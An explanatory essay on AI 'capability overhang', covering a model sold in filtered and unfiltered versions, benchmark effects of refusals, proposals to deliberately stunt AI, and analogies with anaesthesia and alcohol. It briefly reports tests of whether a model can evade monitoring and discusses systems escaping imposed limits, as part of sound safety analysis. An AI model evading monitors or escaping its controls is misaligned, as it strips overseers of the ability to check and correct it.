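# Capability overhang: whether removing an artificial restriction could suddenly unlock many abilities at once

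## What is meant by a capability overhang

A capability overhang is a set of abilities that an artificial intelligence (AI) system already has, or could gain quickly, but does not currently show. In the version that matters most for AI safety, people place a restriction on a system that hides some of its abilities, and many of them appear at once when someone lifts it. Writers also use "overhang" for other gaps, some of which involve no restriction.

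### One model under two names

In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a single model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. According to the system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, the two products share the same weights (Anthropic, 2026). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to any input. The products differ in the safeguards around the model. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and keep the main model from answering when they detect one.

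Anthropic ran Fable 5 on four cybersecurity tests in a mode that blocks flagged requests, and it made no progress on any of them. Mythos 5 has the same weights with the safeguards off. In one test, it wrote working exploits for flaws in an outdated version of the Firefox browser in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%). On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known software flaw from a short description, it succeeded 83.8% of the time on a single try.

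The zero result accurately describes the product, since a Fable 5 customer who asks it for an exploit will not get one, but it is worthless as a measure of ability. To interpret such results, we need to distinguish what a system can do under favourable conditions, what it does by default when given only a task, and what its operator permits.

Default behaviour is the easiest of these to overlook because it looks so much like ability. ExploitBench, a test built on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, awards up to 16 points for successive steps towards a full exploit. Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 points per attempt. In a second set of runs, the testing software told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early on its own, and the average rose to 10.75. That difference is small enough to be chance, though the successor model, Mythos 5.1, also improved, from 11.80 to 12.61. The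 safeguards were off throughout, so permission played no part in the difference. When Anthropic tried Fable 5's safeguards on the same test, they flagged 407 of 410 runs.

Outside testers had to make the same distinctions with less information. In ordinary use, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports how this affected scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 filled in for the blocked answers and at 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure, which moved it from second place to 94th. The higher score includes another model's answers and the lower one includes zeros for questions the model never got to attempt, so neither measures the underlying model's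 ability. Outside testers could not run Mythos 5 to settle the matter because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

### Where abilities come from, and how testers find them

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first run in which a training program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Post-training comes afterwards and shapes the model's behaviour, partly by teaching it which requests to decline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the versions that followed in September, says post-training is meant to make the model an assistant whose conduct fits a set of values the company has published.

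A restriction can be outside a model's weights or in them. Fable 5's classifiers are outside the weights, and Anthropic can switch them off for a particular customer without changing the model. A refusal learned in post-training is in the weights, so removing it means changing them or going back to a version that never had it. Anthropic's developers have such versions during training, which they call "helpful-only". Even the permissive product, with "safeguards off", therefore still has trained refusals. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes a passage of the September system card according to which the fallback models answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused on its own.

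A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A model's score depends on its weights, but just as much on the harness (the software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act), the time allowed, any filter applied and the scoring rule. On two tests of computer work, as paddo notes from the same document, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 received a zero for each task on which the safeguards intervened.

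Elicitation is the effort to get a system to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, better tools or a little further training. It matters because a poor score under weak elicitation is only a lower bound on the system's ability. In Anthropic's tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, Mythos 5 at first did worse than Mythos Preview, its predecessor from April. After an automated search for better prompts, or some further training on examples of success, it came close to the older model's score, so the first result had underestimated its ability. Mythos Preview might also have improved with the same methods, but Anthropic tested it without them.

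A latent ability is one that the trained system has but does not show under its current conditions. The boundary between latent and absent abilities is not sharp. If a better prompt gets a model to write exploits, the ability was already there, because a prompt can hardly teach a model to do that. Results from further training are harder to interpret, because enough training can teach a model nearly anything, and at some point the tester is adding an ability rather than uncovering one. The distinction therefore depends heavily on what counts as "brief further training", which has no agreed limit.

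### Four gaps that share a name

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the model had a capability overhang, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) posted on his blog. Clark meant that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do. Its full range of abilities was "something that we'll get to collectively discover in the coming years", as were the ways people might misuse it. Users close this gap in knowledge by experimenting with the model, which they can do with every safeguard still in place.

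OpenAI gave the term an economic meaning in January 2026. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them. *AI for self empowerment* (2026), a post from the same month, defines it as the gap between what the tools can do and the value that people, businesses and countries actually capture. Someone can narrow the first gap without narrowing the second, for example by having a model reason at length about trivial questions.

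The report estimates the gap in use by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of intermediate text a model generates before it answers. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a heavy user (at the 95th percentile) used seven times as many as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. Leading countries used three times as many per person as lagging ones. OpenAI also found that 19% of the people who used its business product in a given month had never tried data analysis and 14% had never tried the reasoning models. I would not put much weight on the factor of seven. OpenAI itself calls the comparison an imperfect proxy, since it does not show the most the tools can do, and some of the difference must come from people who have harder work to give the model. OpenAI also sells the service it recommends using more heavily. But I find it easy to believe the general observation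 that most subscribers don't use features available to them.

A third use of the word concerns hardware. A compute overhang is computing power that is available for training but unused, so a developer could later use it all at once.

From here on, "capability overhang" means abilities that a system has, or could gain quickly, but that a restriction keeps from showing. A restriction is a limit that people place on a system and could lift, so a plain inability does not count. If a model cannot prove a theorem with any prompt, tool or amount of time, its failure is not due to a restriction.

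Evidence for one of these gaps is little evidence for the others, because different things close them. If every ChatGPT subscriber started using the reasoning models tomorrow, the overhang in OpenAI's sense would shrink a great deal, but no model would gain an ability or lose a restriction, since subscribers can already use those models. The Mythos 5 results are not evidence of undiscovered abilities in Clark's sense, because Anthropic knew that the model could write exploits, had measured how well, and built the classifiers for that reason. Idle chips hold no abilities until someone trains a model on them.

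The two gaps can occur in the same system, which is probably why people confuse them. A developer might lift a restriction and find abilities that nobody had tested for. Even then, the claim that the restriction suppressed those abilities needs a comparison of the system with and without it, and the claim that they were unknown needs separate evidence from a record of what testers knew beforehand.

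### Measuring a jump

Everyone expects AI systems to improve, so an improvement after a limit comes off is not very informative by itself. An improvement far out of line with earlier progress would be alarming. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI progress, defines this kind of jump in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). A discontinuity occurs when one advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past trends would predict. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement. The group's example is computer chess, where the playing strength of the best programs jumped in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of progress at the previous rate.

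Measuring jumps in years makes them comparable across different scales and accounts for how steep the trend is. A sudden gain of 20 points is worth five years if the score has been rising by 4 points a year, but only one year if it has been rising by 20. When the trend is exponential, we count doublings and convert them to time, so a jump by a factor *k* is worth *T* × log₂ *k*, where *T* is the doubling time. OpenAI's January report put the doubling time for the length of task that AI can complete at roughly seven months. On that trend, a model that suddenly handled tasks eight times as long would be three doublings, or 21 months, ahead. A five-year jump, as in the chess case, would mean handling tasks about 380 times as long in one step.

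AI Impacts acknowledges that choosing how to extrapolate takes judgement. It also excludes jumps from zero, which would otherwise overwhelm the others. For example, the number of scooters of a given brand goes from none to one on the first day of production, which by this measure is infinitely many years of progress, even though the change is unremarkable. AI Impacts argues that an important jump from zero would normally also show up in some broader measure that already had a history.

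Fable 5's zero has the same defect. The filter produced that score, so it isn't a point on any trend in ability, and the rise from zero to 88.4% can't be read as a sudden gain in ability. The broader measure would be the best score any model had reached on the Firefox test without a filter.

### Three questions for every restriction

The gain from removing a restriction is broad if abilities of different kinds improve together, including some that the restriction was never aimed at. By this test, the gain looks narrow for Fable 5. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of sessions never triggered the fallback, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. In the September versions, the filters also affected some unrelated work. paddo points to Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of technical tasks such as physics simulation and formal proofs, where Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable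 5.1 scored 55.8% because the cyber filters intervened on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. The five-point gap comes from these mistaken blocks rather than from a new ability.

How suddenly an ability appears depends partly on the limit being removed. Some limits can be switched off, which makes the full ability available at once, as it was for the first Mythos 5 customers. Others still leave months of training or engineering to do after they are removed, and during that time people can watch the scores rise and react. The same change can also surprise some people and not others. Mythos 5 could write exploits on its first day with customers, but its developer already had the figures.

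Whether the jump was large against the trend depends on the baseline. On the Firefox test, Mythos Preview had already scored 70.8%, so Mythos 5 was a moderate step up for the partners who had been using Mythos Preview since April. Opus 4.8, the model that answers the public's flagged requests, scored 8.8%, so the step would be very large for a member of the public who suddenly got Mythos 5. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, Mythos 5 83.8% and Opus 4.8 78.1%, so even the public's step would be under six points. Three models are too few to convert any of these steps into years of progress.

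## The argument and the conditions it needs

Writers on AI safety proposed deliberately making AI less capable well before any company sold a model in restricted and unrestricted versions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "stunting" among the ways people might keep control of a system far more intelligent than they are. John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives the examples of running the system on slow hardware, reducing its memory, and limiting the kinds of data it can process.

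Bostrom thought that developers would struggle to judge how much to stunt a system. If they stunt it too much, they have one more piece of dumb software, and if they stunt it too little, it may be clever enough to overcome the handicap. He also had doubts about restricting a system's data. A sufficiently intelligent system given only facts about peptide chemistry could infer a good deal about other subjects from them, or work things out by reasoning alone.

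Four years later, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed specific figures for limiting an AI in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. They call an AI artificially stupid at a task when its designers deliberately limit it to match human ability. Video game designers already do this, for example by making a computer-controlled opponent with perfect aim miss its first shot so that the player can tell where the attack is coming from. For artificial general intelligence, Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest caps on memory, processing and computing power, based on estimates for the human brain. They consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe because that is roughly enough to hold the text of the English Wikipedia. Working memory would hold two or three items at a time, fewer than the seven or so that people manage, and built-in delays would slow image processing to a human pace.

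*Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020) repeated the storage and working-memory figures. That year OpenAI introduced GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The storage cap therefore already had little to do with how companies were building AI.

The paper argued that hardware caps would not be enough, because a program might use its computing power more efficiently than the brain does, and a system with an internet connection might buy more. It therefore assumed further limits in software, including a bar on the system rewriting its own code. It also conceded that a system so heavily constrained might not be generally intelligent.

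Bostrom, Trazzi and Yampolskiy were mostly worried that the system would escape its limits, whereas the overhang argument is about people removing them. A developer might remove a limit to win customers, or a later owner might remove it without knowing why it was there. If a system had to be limited to be safe, it is presumably dangerous without those limits.

### The argument as premises

The argument runs as follows:

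1. People place a restriction on an AI system, and the restriction lowers its performance on many kinds of task.
2. The system has abilities, or could gain them quickly, that it does not show under the restriction.
3. Someone lifts the restriction.
4. Therefore many abilities appear at once, and the system jumps well above the past trend.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the comparison with a person whose faculties return when a drug wears off. None of the three premises is far-fetched, and the two Claude products satisfy the second and third for at least one kind of ability. But the premises don't establish the conclusion. All three could be true even if the hidden abilities were few, the restriction came off over several years, and another company had sold an equally able system all along. A small worked example shows what else has to be true.

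### Eight tasks and one shared factor

Suppose that a system's performance on a task equals *r* × *a*, where *a* is its latent ability at that task and *r* is a factor between 0 and 1 that is the same for every task. *r* might represent working memory, speed, or anything else that all the tasks draw on. With no restriction, *r* is 1. The system passes a task if its performance is at least 0.5.

Suppose a system has latent abilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 on eight tasks. At *r* = 0.5, its best score is 0.45, so it fails all eight, and a tester who records only passes and failures will conclude that it cannot do any of them. At *r* = 1, it passes six. The table shows the results for values of *r* in between, and the results when a second shared factor, fixed at 0.7, also multiplies every score.

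| Shared factor *r* | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average performance | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Tasks passed | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Tasks passed with a second factor of 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Average performance doubles between the first column and the last, but the number of passes rises from zero to six because of the pass mark. The system passes a task once *r* reaches 0.5/*a*, which is 0.56 for the strongest task and 0.83 for the weakest of the six. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 1 in a single step therefore crosses all six thresholds.

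Real restrictions affect tasks less evenly than the one in this example. With Fable 5's classifiers, *r* was close to 1 for most tasks and close to 0 for a few. The example is the case most favourable to the overhang argument, and even there the six passes depend on five conditions.

### Five conditions

The abilities have to exist already. Lifting the restriction does nothing for the two weakest tasks, which the system fails at every value of *r*. Bostrom's examples of stunting differ in this respect. Slow hardware leaves everything the system has learned in place, but a system that has only ever processed peptide chemistry may have no other abilities to release, and lifting the limit on its data merely allows it to start learning. The definition of an overhang also includes abilities that a system "could gain quickly", so the length of the missing training matters. If it takes a weekend,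 the abilities still arrive almost at once, but if it takes a year, they arrive at about the speed of ordinary development.

The tasks must also share the limit. If *r* has no effect on the tasks with latent abilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the system passes those three while the restriction is on, and lifting it adds only three more. If each of the eight tasks has a separate limit, lifting one adds at most one pass. The video game opponent has a separate limit of this kind, since letting it aim properly improves only its shooting. A cap on working memory is a better candidate for a shared limit because many tasks require storing intermediate results.

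The abilities arrive suddenly only if someone lifts the limit in one step. If *r* rises by 0.1 a year, the system gains one task in the first year, two in the second, one in the third, two in the fourth and none in the fifth. It ends up with the same six passes, but they are spread over four years, and people can treat the first as a warning about the rest. In many cases people can choose whether to lift a restriction all at once or gradually, but not where a policy has capped training and the training still has to be done.

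The full jump also requires that no other limit takes over when the first is lifted. With a second shared factor at 0.7, lifting the restriction from 0.5 to 1 releases three tasks instead of six. If the developer lifts the second limit first, while *r* is still 0.5, the system passes no new tasks, and lifting *r* afterwards releases all six. A tester who lifts one restriction at a time could conclude that a limit is unimportant when it is holding back half of what the system can do. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's scheme would make this mistake likely because it caps storage, working memory and processing speed together, so a developer who relaxed only the storage cap might see very little change.

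The last condition of the argument for a jump above the trend is that nobody is already using a less restricted system of similar ability. If a competitor's unrestricted system has latent abilities a tenth lower on every task, it still passes the same six tasks, because 0.6 × 0.9 is 0.54. When the first developer lifts its restriction, its own customers see six new abilities, but everyone else could already buy those abilities from the competitor. AI Impacts makes a similar point about software that people can copy cheaply. A good new audio player can spread to many machines very fast, but on each of them it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Mythos 5's first customers likewise already had Mythos Preview, which was only slightly worse.

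The argument needs all five conditions to hold together, which can be unlikely even if each one is likely. For example, if each had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about 17% of the time. The 70% figure is invented for illustration, and the conditions are surely not independent.

Removing a restriction can be harmful even if one of the conditions isn't met. If a narrow restriction blocks only the ability to write browser exploits, unlocking that one ability may be enough to cause harm. The conditions are for the stronger claim that many abilities arrive together and surprise the world.

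### Long tasks make gains look sudden

The pass mark of 0.5 turned a doubling into a jump from zero tasks to six. Long tasks have the same effect without an explicit pass mark. Suppose a job has 50 steps, an error at any step ruins it, and errors are independent. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). At 95% per step it finishes 7.7% of the time, and at 99%, 60.5%.

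So an improvement of nine percentage points in reliability makes success more than a hundred times as likely. If the examiner gave credit for each correct step, the average score would rise from 45 out of 50 to 49.5. On a job with only five steps, the same improvement would raise the success rate from 59% to 95%, a substantial gain but far from a breakthrough.

The calculation exaggerates the effect for any system that can notice and repair its own mistakes, because such a system finishes more often at 90% and so has less room for a leap. But the leap is more than an artifact of the scoring, since a customer who needs the whole job done gets almost nothing from the first system and a good deal from the second. AI Impacts gives the example of boats, which can improve steadily for a long time before one can reach the next island. A leap in finished jobs doesn't imply that anything equally abrupt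 happened inside the system.

The arithmetic also applies to restrictions. A system that never makes an error might run behind a filter that wrongly stops it at 2% of steps. If one stop ends the job, the system completes 36% of 50-step jobs. Removing the filter raises that to 100%, and the gain appears in every field where the jobs are long. To someone looking only at the scores, many abilities would seem to appear at once, although the system was already choosing the right move at every step.

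### Do abilities appear abruptly as models grow?

Researchers have argued for years over whether language models gain abilities abruptly as they get larger. The dispute is relevant to whether many abilities can depend on one missing component, but it doesn't test the overhang argument directly, because making a model larger is different from removing a restriction on an existing one.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model's general skill at predicting text improves smoothly enough with size, data and computing power for developers to forecast it. Particular abilities can improve much less smoothly. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion weights added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, but accuracy was 8% with 13 billion weights and 80% with 175 billion. The paper compares this to the weather,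 where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

Sceptics replied that the scoring produced many of these jumps, for the reason the 50-step job illustrates. An answer to an addition problem, for example, is marked right only if every digit is right. They argued that giving partial credit would show a smooth improvement.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that each side was partly right. They trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size had the same training data and differed only in the random choices made at the start and during training. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one of networks that had learned a general method and one of networks that had not. As the networks got larger, the proportion in the successful cluster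 grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A developer who trains one model at each size sees only one of the possible results at that size, and so may well see a jump. The two clusters remained under a continuous score instead of an all-or-nothing one, so strict scoring cannot be the whole explanation.

They also ran a version of the experiment on real language models. They made 80 copies of a model with half a billion weights, randomly reset some of the final layers in each, and trained the copies further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies split into two groups: one scored close to zero because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. A model three times the size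 learned the format reliably from the same mixture.

The answer format is a small example of a shared bottleneck. A model that can't produce a valid answer fails in every subject, regardless of its knowledge, and once it learns the format, its scores can rise in all of them together. But this bottleneck is mostly in the test. A model might answer legal questions well in conversation and still score poorly on MMLU because it can't pick a letter. The experiment also differs from ordinary practice, since the copies were small and further training did not restore the original model's scores.

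*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of a bottleneck inside a network. An attention pattern determines which earlier pieces of text a model draws on when it predicts the next one. The researchers studied five sizes of a family of small models called Pythia, with ten training runs at each size and copies saved at many points in each run. On the simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, a model's probability of answering correctly stayed very low for a long time, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The jump came at a different point in each run. Larger models usually made the jump earlier, and some of the smallest never did.

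They then took the attention patterns from just after the jump and put them into the copy of the model from just before it. With the patterns from 16 attention units, the earlier copy recovered most of the later one's performance. Nearly everything else the task required was evidently there already. The ability was therefore latent in a fairly strict sense, which supports the idea that a system can lack an ability because it is missing only one component.

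The experiment offers much less support for many abilities appearing at once. The patterns were specific to the task, and several had to be present together. In another experiment, a one-layer network was trained on an artificial problem with 16 separate parts. It learned each part suddenly, but at different times and in an order that changed between training runs. If abilities generally arrive like this, each one may appear abruptly while the total rises in small steps, which would also help to explain why general skill improves so smoothly. For all of them to arrive at once, something would have to hold them all back and then stop. A shared restriction could do that, but growth in model size apparently doesn't, at least in networks this small.

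### How often technologies jump

The argument's conclusion is a discontinuity, so it matters how common discontinuities are. AI Impacts called the base rate for large ones "extremely low" after verifying about five examples, each worth more than ten years of progress. The group later searched more thoroughly and found more. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons, clearly pushed a trend ahead by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate.

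On average, a trend had only about a 0.1% chance per year of such a jump, but the jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in the data. At least one occurred in 32% of the trends. That figure is an upper bound for trends in general, because the researchers mostly chose trends that somebody had suggested might be discontinuous. Grace concluded that large discontinuities were more common than she had thought.

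The full results from AI Impacts (2015), last updated in March 2021, separate features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to its purpose. The 16 trends in product features averaged two jumps of a century or more per trend, while the six trends in product performance had none. Two of the trends concerned AI (the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and error rates in an image recognition contest), and neither had a jump of even ten years. That is a small sample from before the current language models, but the figures suggest more caution about a claimed jump in overall usefulness than about a jump on one particular benchmark.

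The historical case most like an overhang is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Ships had held the record for the fastest crossing until then, and Alcock and Brown's converted bomber was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. AI Impacts estimates that the jump equalled 351 years of earlier progress in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean. Aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years but lacked the range to cross, so those gains all affected the record at once when an aircraft could fly that far. According to Grace, if the Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

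Aircraft range fits the argument's idea of one limit holding back something else. But aircraft simply could not fly far enough, and no one could have changed that just by deciding to. Overcoming the limit also affected only speed over a single route, and anyone who followed aviation already knew how fast aircraft were. Grace similarly notes that people could plausibly have predicted the intercontinental missile's jump in speed by watching the trend in rockets. An overhang does not have to be a surprise if someone measures the abilities where the limit doesn't apply.

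AI Impacts thinks such build-ups are rare because somebody will usually have already used any cheap way to improve a product. The group applies this to the idea that adding hardware alone could suddenly produce far better AI. If extra hardware gave outsized returns, developers would already have been buying it, and no large gain would be left. The same reasoning applies to thresholds. Suppose that guns were a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, up to the point where the costs offset most of the benefit. Bullet speed might jump, but the value buyers got for their money would hardly jump at all.

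A developer who restricts a model knowingly leaves an easy gain unused, since removing a filter takes far less work than training a new model. The base rate of sudden jumps comes mostly from trends in which nobody was holding back on purpose, so it probably understates the risk of a jump when a strict restriction is removed.

The base rate still matters, though, because the pressure it reflects continues after someone imposes a limit. The more valuable the hidden abilities are, the more reason a developer has to sell them to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and the more reason competitors have to offer them without the restriction. Either would weaken the fifth condition. Because a restriction at one company mostly affects that company's customers, a large gap between what the world's systems can do and what they show would require all the leading developers to obey a restriction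 for a long time.

Measuring a jump after a restriction is also difficult because the result depends on which years we extrapolate from. Suppose scores rise steadily, stay flat for three years under a restriction that everyone observes, and then return to the old trend line when it ends. The return looks enormous compared with the flat years, but it is not a discontinuity compared with the earlier trend, because the scores are where that trend predicted. Either way, people who had adapted to the flat years would have to absorb three years of change in a day.

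### An overhang has no threshold of its own

Some writers on AI progress object that an overhang can't by itself produce a jump. Suppose a powerful system exploits a large stock of some unused resource, such as spare computing power. A slightly weaker system, with somewhat worse algorithms or less training data, could have exploited the same stock a little earlier, and a weaker one earlier still. Because the resource doesn't suddenly become usable, these systems would use it up gradually, and progress would be fast but continuous.

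People who defend the overhang argument usually concede most of this. They say an overhang can only enlarge a jump that something else causes. If using the spare computing power depends on a particular insight, the first system built after that insight can use all of it at once. The insight causes the jump, and the amount of spare computing power determines its size. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the ease of copying software, which may amplify an existing discontinuity but could hardly create one.

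When a restriction is deliberate, a decision to lift it, rather than an insight, releases the latent abilities. In the example with eight tasks, that decision raises *r* from 0.5 to 1. If every latent ability were half as large, the same increase would release nothing, since the best task would reach only 0.45. Nothing would be released with the original abilities either if *r* stayed at 0.5. The objection therefore succeeds against the version of the argument in which abilities emerge suddenly just because they have accumulated, but it is much weaker when a company or a government can change *r* in an afternoon.

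The number of tasks the system would pass without the restriction can also grow while the restriction stays in place. At *r* = 0.5, the latent abilities in the example could all rise to 0.99, increasing that number from six to eight, and the restricted system would still not pass a single task. A tester who recorded scores as well as passes would see the average score climb from 0.32 to almost 0.5, and one who occasionally ran the system without the restriction would know exactly how many tasks it could pass. With that information, the developer could raise *r* in stages and stop if the first newly passed task was dangerous.

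## Drugs that impair thinking, and what they show about AI

A sedative or several strong drinks can dull a person's memory, attention and reasoning at the same time. When the drug wears off, the person can do mental arithmetic and hold a phone number in mind again without relearning how, because the drug never removed those abilities. A restriction might dull an AI system in the same way, and lifting it could then restore many abilities at once.

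The drug comparison assumes that one drug can suppress many abilities without destroying them, and that the abilities return together. Experiments on volunteers and surgical patients can test these assumptions in humans. Finding out whether anything in a language model works like a drug requires experiments on models.

### Waking from anaesthesia

Most surgical patients wake from anaesthesia with their abilities, memories and knowledge of the world intact. But Garcia, Rothman and Fitzpatrick (2017) point out in *Waking Up to a New Model for Studying Neural Systems* that even brief unconsciousness can cause serious and irreversible losses if it results from injury or interrupted brain metabolism. An anaesthetised patient and a badly injured one would both score zero on any test of thinking, but only the anaesthetised patient has a full set of latent abilities.

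*Recovery of consciousness and cognition after general anesthesia in humans* (Mashour, Palanca and colleagues, 2021) measured how those abilities come back. The researchers gave half of 60 healthy volunteers, whose average age was 27, the inhaled anaesthetic isoflurane for three hours at a depth used for surgery. Nobody had an operation, so surgery could not confuse the results. The researchers played repeated recorded commands to squeeze the left or right hand, and counted volunteers as conscious once they had obeyed two sets of commands in a row. The volunteers then took six computer tests and repeated them every half hour for three hours.

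The other 30 volunteers stayed awake, reading or watching television, and took the same tests on the same schedule. Comparing the two groups accounted for the effect of practice. People get better at such tests by repeating them, so someone who has only returned to an earlier score may still be impaired.

Immediately after waking, the anaesthetised volunteers were slower and less accurate than before on all six tests. On five, their speed had fallen by more than five standard deviations (a measure of how much scores ordinarily vary). One drug had therefore suppressed a wide range of abilities, as assumed in the comparison.

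But the abilities returned at different times. Executive function, which includes abstract and flexible thinking, returned first. The researchers had expected it to return last, because earlier work suggested that recovery moves from the back of the brain to the front. They tested it by having people sort objects by rules they had to work out for themselves, and estimated a 95% probability that accuracy on this test recovered more than half an hour before accuracy on a test of working memory. Processing speed, attention and reaction time also took longer to recover.

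After three hours, the anaesthetised group was about as accurate as the awake group but still slightly slower on four of the six tests. The paper's text and table list different sets of four, but both include the tests of abstraction, working memory and matching symbols to digits.

Mashour and colleagues chose isoflurane partly because it wears off slowly, which makes differences in recovery easier to see. With a faster drug, abilities might have returned closer together. But grogginess does not fully explain the delay. Two measures of the complexity of the brain's electrical activity had returned to normal just before the volunteers regained consciousness, and their test scores were worst soon afterwards. Restoring whatever general condition those measures track therefore did not immediately restore all the other abilities.

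The volunteers regained their faculties one after another over an afternoon. That looks gradual hour by hour, but it is almost instantaneous compared with the years they had taken to acquire these abilities.

### Reversing a sedative on purpose

Giving an antidote is more like switching a restriction off than loosening it gradually, as happens when a drug wears off. In *Effect of flumazenil on recovery of memory following recovery of consciousness*, Nobukuni, Shirozu and colleagues (2025) tested an antidote in a study of 44 women who had breast surgery under remimazolam, a very short-acting sedative from the benzodiazepine family. After the patients had woken up, doctors gave half of them flumazenil, which blocks the action of benzodiazepines.

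Once the patients could state their own names, they looked for a few seconds at a poster with simple pictures, such as a car, a dog and a banana, and identified what was on it. An hour later, 21 of the 22 patients who had received the antidote remembered the poster, compared with 9 of the 22 who had not.

The antidote, flumazenil, stopped the sedative from working while it was still in the body. The researchers estimated that the two groups had similar concentrations of the sedative at its site of action, both on waking and an hour later. The patients saw the poster nine minutes after the injection on average, so this is good evidence that lifting a chemical restriction can restore an ability within minutes.

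It is evidence about only one ability, though. Nobukuni and colleagues mention other research in which patients recovered their coordination more slowly after remimazolam than after the anaesthetic propofol, even with flumazenil. The anaesthetists in the poster trial also knew who had received the antidote, although the patients and the person who assessed their memories did not. All the patients knew to expect a memory test, so they may have paid more attention to the poster than people normally would.

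The patients who were not given the antidote also show how a test can miss an impairment. They were awake, knew their names and could describe the poster correctly, so an examiner who stopped there would have found nothing wrong. The impairment became visible only an hour later, when more than half could not remember what they had seen.

### Uneven effects

If a drug worked like the single shared factor in the eight-task example, it would reduce every ability in the same proportion. Alcohol is a good candidate because it acts throughout the brain, strengthening a chemical signal that inhibits nerve cells and weakening one that excites them.

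In *Dose-Related Effects of Alcohol on Cognitive Functioning* (2012), Dry, Burns and colleagues gave 28 adults three doses of vodka and orange juice about an hour apart, while another 28 drank only juice. Both groups took six tests at each stage. At a blood alcohol concentration of 0.10%, a little above the legal limit for driving in many countries, the drinkers' working memory was 1.28 standard deviations worse than the sober group's. Their ability to plan an efficient route between 70 points was only 0.45 standard deviations worse, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

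The effects also built up differently across tests. After the first dose, at an alcohol level of about 0.05%, the drinkers were much worse at withholding a response when a rare target appeared, and further drinks made little difference. On the harder version of a dot-joining test, they showed no clear impairment until the highest dose. So the dose affected the pattern of abilities as well as their overall level.

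The participants knew whether they were drinking alcohol, so expectation may have affected their results. Dyer, Barbey and colleagues (2025) used a placebo in *Temporal Dynamics of Subtle Cognitive Change*, although many participants could tell the difference. They tested 30 young adults on one day with alcohol and one day with the placebo. Forty-five minutes after the last drink, participants averaged 11.9 with alcohol and 29.9 with the placebo on a test of remembering where patterns had appeared. Their average scores on a test of matching symbols to digits were much closer, at 35.4 and 41.4.

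Recovery was also uneven. Three hours after the last drink, reaction times were no longer clearly slower on average than on the placebo day, but they were still more erratic. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the tablet tests, so they have a stake in showing that the tests can detect impairment, but much less of a stake in the order in which the impairments disappear.

More selective drugs make the contrast sharper. Scopolamine blocks some of the effects of acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that the brain needs to form memories. In *Acetylcholine modulates the temporal dynamics of human theta oscillations during memory*, Gedankien, Tan and colleagues (2023) gave the drug to 12 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients saw lists of 12 words, did some simple algebra and then tried to recall the words. They recalled 31.2%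 on a placebo and 10.3% on scopolamine. Their accuracy at algebra was almost the same, 91.9% on the placebo and 91.6% on scopolamine, although they took longer on scopolamine.

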